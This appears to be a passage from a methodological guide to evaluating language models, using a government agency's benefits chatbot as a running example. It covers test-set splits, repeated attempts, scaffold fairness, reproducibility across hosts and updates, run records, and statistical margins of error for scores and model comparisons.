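The Network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. Evaluators use an exploratory set of two to five items to see how the model behaves, a tuning set of 70–80% of the items to improve the prompts and settings, and an evaluation set of 20–30% for the final score. If the agency has 200 questions, it could split them 4, 146 and 50 and proceed like this:

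1. It divides the questions at random and puts the 50 aside, where nobody working on the prompts can see them.
2. It runs the four exploratory questions and reads the full replies, looking for problems such as an answer in the wrong format or a needless refusal.
3. It runs the 146 tuning questions with a simple prompt to get a baseline.
4. It sorts the failures. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI agents, separates spurious failures from real ones. A broken link to the rulebook would be spurious, while misunderstanding a rule that the chatbot had read would be real.
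5. It repairs the spurious failures and tries to reduce the real ones by changing the prompt, the tools or the reasoning effort. It records each change, the reason for it and the effect, including changes that didn't help.
6. It fixes the settings and runs the 50 evaluation questions. If a real failure appears now, it counts against the model.

Keeping the 50 questions apart prevents the agency from mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose it tried ten prompts, each with a true success rate of 75%, on the same 50 questions. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 84% on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever model the agency had tuned most.

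One of the scaffolds in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) improved automatically, using feedback from the same tasks that later produced its final score. The score rose with all three models tested, but the paper warns that this does not show that the scaffold is better than the others.

### When the split is worth its cost

A score from 50 questions is much less certain than one from 200. If a model gets about 75% right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points on 50 questions and 6 points on all 200. The smaller set is also a poor check on the agency's 2% limit on costly answers. On 50 questions, a model meets the limit if it gives at most one such answer, so a model whose true rate was 5% would pass about 28% of the time, compared with about 3% on 200 questions.

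If the agency writes one prompt in advance and doesn't change it, the agency has no reason to split the questions and should use all 200 for the score. Splitting them becomes worthwhile when the agency tries many prompts or settings, and more so if it tunes one model more than the other.

The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. With 2,000 questions, the agency could tune on 200 and score on 1,800, for a margin of error of about 2 points. With only 200 questions, it could tune on about 50 and score on 150, which would widen the margin to about 7 points.

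A very small tuning set can be risky. Aali and colleagues had only 70 items for tuning on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, although one of their optimisers is meant to have at least 200. With that optimiser's prompts, scores rose for four of the six models, but Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 64.7% to 56.5%.

Unlike users of a fixed benchmark, the agency has many more questions in its records. It could write quick reference answers to some of them for a separate tuning set and keep all 200 carefully prepared questions for the final score.

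### Scoring over several attempts

Suppose a model solves a particular item 30% of the time. If it gets one attempt, its chance of success is 30%. If it gets five independent attempts and any success counts, it fails only when all five fail, so its chance of success is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

or 83%. If at least three of the five attempts must succeed, the chance is 16%, and if all five must succeed, it is 0.2%. Averaging the five results leaves the expected score at 30% and makes the estimate steadier.

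Researchers call the rule that counts any success in five attempts "pass@5", or "pass@k" for *k* attempts. It suits tasks where the right answer can be identified, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. It also suits cases where an attacker loses little by failing four times. It would mislead the agency, because a claimant who received five different answers wouldn't know which to believe.

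McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts.

Letting a model submit several answers within one attempt has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. Even the smaller gain depends on crediting the best answer submitted. When the researchers credited only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

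### The dispute over fairness

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same settings or tune each one separately. Equal settings can understate the ability of a model that works badly with the chosen scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a product of the model's developer. Giving every model the same low token limit holds back newer models more than older ones.

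Tuning the setup separately for each model makes the result depend on the evaluator's skill, patience and budget. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks optimising for the test. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Developers also have an obvious interest in tuning their own models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard where developers can supply their own prompts for embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings.

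A model doesn't always score higher with its developer's own scaffold than with a shared one. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with a simple shared scaffold. With their developers' own products, they scored 73.6% and 69.8%, respectively. The benchmark has only 53 tasks, so these gaps amount to about one task and three tasks.

Evaluators can reduce the disagreement by reporting each result for a specific combination of model, effort level and scaffold, as Dan and colleagues do. They can also give each model the same allowance for tuning. The agency might allow two days and twenty versions of the prompt for each of its two models. The result would still depend on the skill of the agency's staff, but the finished chatbot's performance will depend on it too. If model B needs a month of specialist work to overtake model A, an agency with one developer should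 probably buy A.

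## Recording a run so that others can repeat it

Suppose the agency runs model A on its 200 questions, finds 88% of the answers correct and rejects the model for falling short of the required 90%. The supplier disputes the figure, and an outside auditor is asked to check it. How much the auditor can check depends on what the agency kept from the run.

### Three ways to check a result

The auditor can mark the stored answers again, rerun the agency's code, or rebuild the test from its written description.

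| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring the stored answers | The answers, the reference answers and the marking rules | Marking errors and faults in the software that extracts answers | Mistakes from before the model replied, such as a wrong setting |
| Rerunning the same code | The code, the questions, the settings and access to the same model | Lucky or unlucky runs, hosting faults and changes to the model | Errors in the code, which will recur |
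| Rebuilding the test from its description | A full description, the questions and access to the model | Errors in the original code and choices that nobody wrote down | The cause of a difference, unless the auditor can also see the original code and transcripts |

Rescoring is the cheapest check because nobody has to pay for new answers, and it still works after a provider has withdrawn the model. Verma's comparison of three extraction rules on GSM8K was one such check. Rescoring by people is less exact than rescoring by software. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that markers in the Network's ten-language test of model safeguards occasionally changed their verdict when they looked at the same item again.

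The agency checks repeatability when it reruns its own code, and an auditor checks reproducibility by rebuilding the test from the agency's description. Reproducibility is harder to achieve because the description has to cover every choice that affects the score.

### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score, $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

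$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature (*T*) gives the top-scoring token most of the probability, and at zero the software always takes that token. Identical prompts should then produce identical replies, but on most servers they don't.

This happens because computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The agency's results can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect on each score is tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one comes first, and the rest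 of the reply then follows from a different token.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured how much a model's replies vary at temperature zero in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a scorer that looked for "New York" would have passed all 1,000 despite the different wording.

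Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the parts of the server software that add up numbers with versions that add them in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 replies were now identical. The fix slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a popular program for running models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that the method requires engineers to write new low-level code and imposes a fixed slowdown.

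Evaluators can use the fix only on servers they control. Even there, a different chip or software version may change the replies.

Agents add another source of variation, because the computer they work on affects what they can finish. Anthropic ran the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of computing resources. Under the strictest, a momentary jump in memory use could shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

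### The same model from different hosts

Differences between hosting companies can be much larger than rounding effects. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking firm, began measuring how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves. It runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference and gives that reference and each host the same three tests, which cover tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. A host is "at parity" if its result falls within the 95% confidence interval of the reference, with allowance for uncertainty in both sets of runs.

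For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool use, compared with 37% for the reference, because hosts differ in how they read and format a model's requests to use a tool. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on reply length scored half the reference or less on scientific reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored on par with the reference, so the effect of the choice of host varies widely between models.

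Customers often suspect hosts of quantizing models, or storing their weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's platform for comparing models, warns that some hosts may do this without saying so. The effect on scores can be hard to detect. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collected published results for mid-sized open models and found that many of the reported losses from quantization were smaller than the benchmarks' sampling noise.

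An outsider who finds a difference may not be able to explain it. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B by sending each the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and measuring how far the replies departed from a reference. The hosts varied substantially, but a large departure can result from either heavy quantization or a harmless difference in the template around each message.

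A setting may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss when requests came through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who recorded only "high effort" would have recorded a setting that was never applied. Token counts can reveal such faults. In the Artificial Analysis tests of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring hosts produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference.

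The date of a run matters too. Epoch AI found that hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and notes that developers usually fix such faults over time. Evaluators who test a model in its first week, when interest is greatest, are therefore the most likely to encounter them.

### Silent updates and withdrawn models

A provider can also change a model while keeping its name. Many providers offer both an alias, which points to whichever version they currently recommend, and a snapshot, a dated name for one fixed version. DeepSeek has offered the alias `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times.

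*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about the models they serve. All nine offered dated or versioned model names. Five documented names that customers can use to stay on one snapshot, and two published a list of the snapshots that their aliases currently point to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they reach is the one in the developer's safety report. Even when a customer chooses a snapshot, the developer can still change filters, hidden instructions and the routing of requests. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed (the number that starts the random draws) does not prevent these changes.

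Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to notice changes. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities in the formula above) of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so they average several requests from each of two periods and calculate the typical gap between the averages:

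$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. To see whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the method shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and recalculates *S* each time. In tests on small open models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions.

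Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected nine changes across 14 models at Fireworks, about 2.2 per model per year, and 11 across 71 models at Chutes, or about 0.8. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and a detected change may not affect benchmark scores. It also requires log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter returned.

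Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently worsened Claude's replies in August and early September 2025. At first, the company could not easily distinguish users' complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Other changes affect only one product. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, a blogger's account of a later incident (ice-ice-bear, 2026), reports that one new line in Claude Code's instructions lowered an evaluation score by 3%, while the API was unaffected. Evaluators who test a whole system therefore have to record the product version as well as the model version.

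When a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can rerun the test, so an auditor can examine only the stored answers. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

### The record to keep

The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received and produced, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. If an LLM judge marks the answers, they should keep its logs as well. This is how the agency's record for model A might look, with invented entries:

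| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Final test, run 1 of 3 |
| Model | `model-a-2026-09-14` (a snapshot, not the alias `model-a-latest`) |
| Provider | The developer's own service; context limit 200,000 tokens |
| Date | 12 October 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 UTC |
| Prompt | `chatbot_prompt_v7`, full text attached |
| Settings | Temperature 1; medium reasoning effort; at most 4,000 tokens per reply; one attempt per question; safeguards on |
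| Tools | Search of the rulebook, using the copy of 1 October 2026 |
| Code | Commit `4f9c2e1` |
| Test | `benefits_questions` v1.2.0, 200 questions |
| Scorer | Caseworkers' marking guide v1.1.0, two markers per answer |
| Errors | 3 requests timed out and succeeded on the second try; no missing answers |
| Files | 200 answers, 200 transcripts and 400 marking sheets in folder `2026-10-12-A1` |
| Result | 176 correct (88%); 3 costly errors (1.5%) |

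A commit is a saved state of the code with its own identifier, so the auditor can retrieve the exact code that the agency ran. For version numbers, the Network suggests a three-part scheme. If the agency fixed a typing error in a question, v1.2.0 would become v1.2.1. Adding twenty questions would make it v1.3.0, and changing what counts as a correct answer would make it v2.0.0. Readers would then know not to compare a v1 score directly with a v2 score.

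The provider, the context limit and the date belong in the record because a model's name doesn't identify the service that a customer receives. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, describe a hosted model as a combination of eight things:

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

A description of a hosted model can include the model variant, provider, request format, context limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. In a study of data from late 2025, hosts of the same model tended to charge similar prices but differed more in speed, context limits and error handling. The study did not measure whether their answers were equally good.

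The row for errors is easy to forget, but the way errors are handled can change the score. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers when it compared hosts, but for its public results it normally reruns them until none are left. Sometimes whole tasks are missing. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure.

The record should state each run's purpose because an evaluation produces many runs. Without that label, someone could later mistake a debugging run for the final test, or pick the best of several tuning runs. The agency should keep the whole record even if it publishes only part of it.

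### What shared software adds

Open-source software can send the questions to the model, deal with failed requests and save the logs. Two examples are Inspect, a library from the UK government, and Moonshot, a toolkit that Singapore's institute uses. Both come with many public benchmarks already installed. Epoch AI uses Inspect for its own evaluations because Inspect collects detailed information on the settings and displays it in a log viewer. Epoch AI also draws on Inspect Evals, a shared collection of benchmark code, so it doesn't have to write every test from scratch.

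Such a tool would automatically fill in most of the technical entries in the agency's record. The agency would still have to write down why it chose medium effort and which copy of the rulebook the chatbot searched.

Two teams that use the same code with the same faulty extractor will get the same wrong score. Agreement between a team using Inspect and a team using Moonshot is therefore better evidence that a score is correct than agreement between two teams using Inspect.

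### How closely the Network's own tests agreed

The Network's first joint test gave three teams a chance to compare results in this way. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, using both Inspect and Moonshot. Their experts met every week and wrote down their choices. These are the results from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

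| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams could not find the cause from the written choices alone. They exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how long it let the model reason. Fixing these differences reduced the gap between Singapore and the United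 States to 0.2 points.

The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The margins in the table match one standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) for a test as long as GSM8K. If the margins are standard errors, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is on the borderline of what chance would explain. The British team used different worked examples, which may account for some of the gap.

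The gaps on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions, came instead from the prompts. The teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much difference they made, and their F1 scores ended up 9.4 points apart. F1 combines how much of a model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. Repeating the runs would not have closed the gap, because the teams were measuring the model under different conditions.

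The Network's multilingual exercise, which it first presented in Paris in February 2025, included more direct repeats. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models in ten languages. It ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, then used the results of a single run for the analysis. Vij and colleagues describe the repeats as "sufficiently consistent", but in that passage they don't say how much the runs differed or how much difference they would have accepted.

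Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to see whether the environment affected the results. Vij and colleagues don't compare these runs with Singapore's. The nearest comparison is for prompt injection, in which a user's message contains instructions meant to override the chatbot's own. Japan's institute reports that 63.7% of these attacks in Japanese succeeded against one model, so about 36% failed. In the joint results, human markers found about 50% of answers to such attacks acceptable for at least one model. The joint figure is approximate, and Japan's apparently comes from automated scoring. For Japanese, the LLM judge and the human markers disagreed on 18.9% of answers, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the gap is due to the computing environment.

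Vij and colleagues list the reliance on single runs as a limitation and recommend several runs in every language.

### Exact repetition or agreement within uncertainty

Even a complete record won't let the auditor obtain the same 200 answers from model A, because a customer of a hosted model can't control the batch size, see the hardware or prevent an update. Only the provider could deliver exact repetition, so an evaluator can't promise it. For this reason, some evaluators may see little point in keeping such detailed records for hosted models.

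Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should not simply accept such variation. If a server gives identical replies to identical requests, engineers can find the cause of any difference between two runs, which makes faults much easier to trace. Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can get this benefit if they accept slower tests.

However, exact repetition doesn't show that a result is right. If Singapore's team had rerun its first GSM8K test on such a server, it would have got 89.9% every time. The team found the fault because other teams had built the test differently and got higher scores.

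For a hosted model, the more useful standard is whether two results agree within their stated uncertainty, as in the parity test that Artificial Analysis uses, but the evaluator has to choose the right uncertainty. With 200 questions, the agency's 88% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points, which mostly reflects which questions happened to be in the test. An auditor who reruns the same 200 questions removes that source of error, so the two scores should be closer together than this margin would allow. Suppose the agency's three runs gave 176, 174 and 177 correct answers and the auditor's run gives 169, or 84.5%. The auditor's score is within 4.5 points of the first run but well outside the range of the agency's three runs. Three runs are too few to prove that something has changed, but the auditor has good reason to compare the transcripts.

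A loose standard would also reward careless work, since a test with very few questions has such a wide margin of error that almost any second result would agree with it. Before the auditor runs anything, the agency and the auditor should therefore agree on how large a difference they will accept. If the auditor's score falls outside that limit and the provider has since updated the model, the auditor can still rescore the agency's stored answers. That would show whether the caseworkers marked them correctly, but not whether the model would give the same answers again.

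## Calculating how uncertain the score is

An auditor who reruns the agency's 200 questions learns how the model does on those questions. The agency also wants to know how the model will do on the questions claimants ask next month. The score's margin of error is different for each purpose, so an evaluator has to choose the purpose before calculating the margin.

### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items. Benchmark accuracy is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model can pass a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Most evaluators want generalized accuracy, because they treat their questions as a sample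 from a wider set of possible questions.

Take a new test of 200 questions and a new pair of models, A and B, with invented results. Model A answers 156 questions correctly, or 78%. If the questions are an independent random sample, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.7 points, so the interval runs from 72.3% to 83.7%. If many evaluators each drew their own 200 questions and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain A's generalized accuracy.

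The margin of error covers only chance, not the effect of tuning prompts on the test questions or faults in the marking. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors for scores given by LLM judges were 53–70% too small when they ignored the choice of judge and prompt.

### What repeated runs can reduce

Two kinds of chance affect A's score. Another 200 questions might have been easier or harder, and A might have answered the same questions differently on another run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

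$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here *x* is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and Var(*x*) measures how much that chance differs between questions. The second term, the average variance of the answers to a single question, shrinks as *K* grows.

Suppose that A always gets 120 of the questions right, gets 72 right half the time, and never gets the other 8. Its 95% margins would be:

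| Runs of the test | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |
| No limit | 0 | 4.0 points |

Running the test enough times would show precisely how well A does on these 200 questions. But the margin for how well A would do on similar questions would never fall below 4.0 points, because it also depends on which questions are in the test, and only adding questions can reduce that part of the uncertainty. A common mistake is to run the test five times and treat the 1,000 answers as answers to 1,000 separate questions. This gives a margin of 2.6 points, which is wrong both for these 200 questions and for similar questions in general.

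Evaluators can estimate how much of a score's uncertainty comes from run-to-run variation with only a few runs if they use the results for each question separately. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulated five runs of 100 questions. An estimate based only on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual questions.

Lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier is a poor substitute for repeated runs. At temperature zero, a model will always get a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. This turns variation between runs into variation between questions, which reruns can't reduce. In Miller's example, it triples the smallest variance an evaluator could reach. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model at a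 setting its users may not have.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Model B answers 148 of the 200 questions correctly, or 74%, which is 4 points behind A. If the two models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{0.0293^2 + 0.0310^2} \approx 0.043$$

and the 95% interval would run from −4.4 to 12.4 points. But the models answered the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them question by question:

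| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 138 | 18 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 34 |

On 172 questions the models did equally well or equally badly. The gap comes entirely from the other 28. Counting +1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right and 0 elsewhere gives an average of 8/200, or 4 points, with a standard error of

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(18+10)/200 - 0.04^2}{200}} \approx 0.026$$

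The paired interval, from −1.2 to 9.2 points, is almost 40% narrower than the first one and requires no extra answers. It still includes zero, so the test does not establish that A is better. It also does not show that the models are equally good, since A could be nine points ahead.

Pairing two models' results by question narrows the interval for the difference between their scores, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. It requires each model's result on every question, so a reader who has only the two published percentages can calculate only the wider, unpaired interval.

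Pairing and repeated runs are most useful together. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If their scores are treated as separate samples, they must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing the scores or averaging many runs reduces this gap to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, scores typically varied more between runs than between questions. All the data came from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for other tests, such as tests of refusals.

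### How many questions a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Evaluators often aim for 80%. If the true gap between A and B is 4 points and the models disagree as often as they did here, the number of questions required is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.1384}{0.04^2} \approx 680$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and 0.1384 is the variance of the question-by-question differences. With only 200 questions, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 4-point gap. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power was about 7.4 points. Without pairing, each model would have to answer about 1,790 questions for the test to detect a 4-point gap with 80% power.

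Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. An evaluator should therefore choose the smallest gap that would matter to the decision and calculate the number of questions before the test, using a variance from a pilot or earlier results. Under different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

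When the number of questions is fixed, collecting more answers per question may help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 questions are about 40 passages, with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than a question on a new passage would.

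Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. For groups of *m* questions with a correlation ρ between scores in the same group, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$$

if the correlation is 0.3. The margin grows by the square root of 2.2, from 5.7 to 8.5 points, and the 200 questions are worth about as much as 91 independent ones.

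Clustering by passage may add much less uncertainty to the gap between A and B. A hard passage that lowers both scores by the same amount doesn't change the gap. Clustering matters for the gap if the differences between the models cluster by passage, which the evaluator can check with the question-level results.

Miller calculated simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H and 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

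Problems built from one template can overlap even more. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school mathematics problem. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten variants from each of ten templates. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

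A test with very few groups contains too little information to estimate the correlation. When Qiu's 40 tasks came from two projects, a standard correction based on those tasks alone gave "95%" intervals that contained the correct value only 53% of the time. With a single project, they never contained it. When the correlation was instead taken from ten earlier submissions to the benchmark, the intervals contained the correct value 94–95% of the time. An evaluator planning a small test can likewise take the correlation from any public results that list each task separately.

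### Small tests and scores near 0% or 100%

If a model answers all 20 questions on a short test correctly, the formula for the standard error gives zero, so the score would be 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show this happening on a real 20-question test of tool use. They also simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

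The Wilson interval fixes the problem for a single score. It includes every true accuracy for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the true accuracy implies:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely before updating on the results. For the same 20 answers, it runs from 84% to 99.9%.

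The agency needs one of these intervals to check the chatbot against its 2% limit on costly answers. The recorded rate of 1.5% (3 of 200) is under the limit, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 4.3%, so the true rate could be twice the limit. With 200 questions, the whole interval would be below 2% only if the chatbot gave no costly answers, in which case its upper end would be 1.9%.

Paired comparisons can fail in the same way. If models A and B have identical results on all 30 questions of a test, the paired formula gives a gap of zero with a margin of error of zero. The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary question that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, which gives a margin of nearly 9 points.

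Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small tests. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, every resample also contains only correct answers, so the interval has no width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found the same problem with nearly every version of the bootstrap and advises against using it on tests with fewer than 100 items.

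### Many comparisons at once

Comparing every pair of models on a six-model leaderboard takes 15 tests, and each test could mistake chance for a real difference. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false winner in 19% of the simulations. Developers who try many prompts and report the best one run a similar risk.

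The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation, it reduced the rate of false winners to 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 gaps between pairs of models were significant before the correction, and three were significant after it.

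One of those three results depended on the method of analysis. A different but equally defensible method gave it a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equal) of 0.0034, just above the corrected cutoff of 0.0033. A ranking that depends on so small a difference is not settled.

The correction uses a stricter cutoff, so more real differences go undetected. An evaluator who cares about only one pair can avoid the correction by naming that pair in the plan.

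### Mixed models and the NIST study

Averages treat every question alike. A generalized linear mixed model, the main tool in AI 800-3, estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is from all the answers together. In a simple version, the probability *p* that model *m* answers question *i* correctly follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_m - d_i$$

where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.3 would have a 79% chance on a question of average difficulty (0) and a 33% chance on a hard one (2). The word "mixed" refers to the two kinds of quantity in the formula. The abilities are fixed numbers to estimate, while the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve that represents all similar questions. Averaging *p* over the whole curve gives the model's generalized accuracy.

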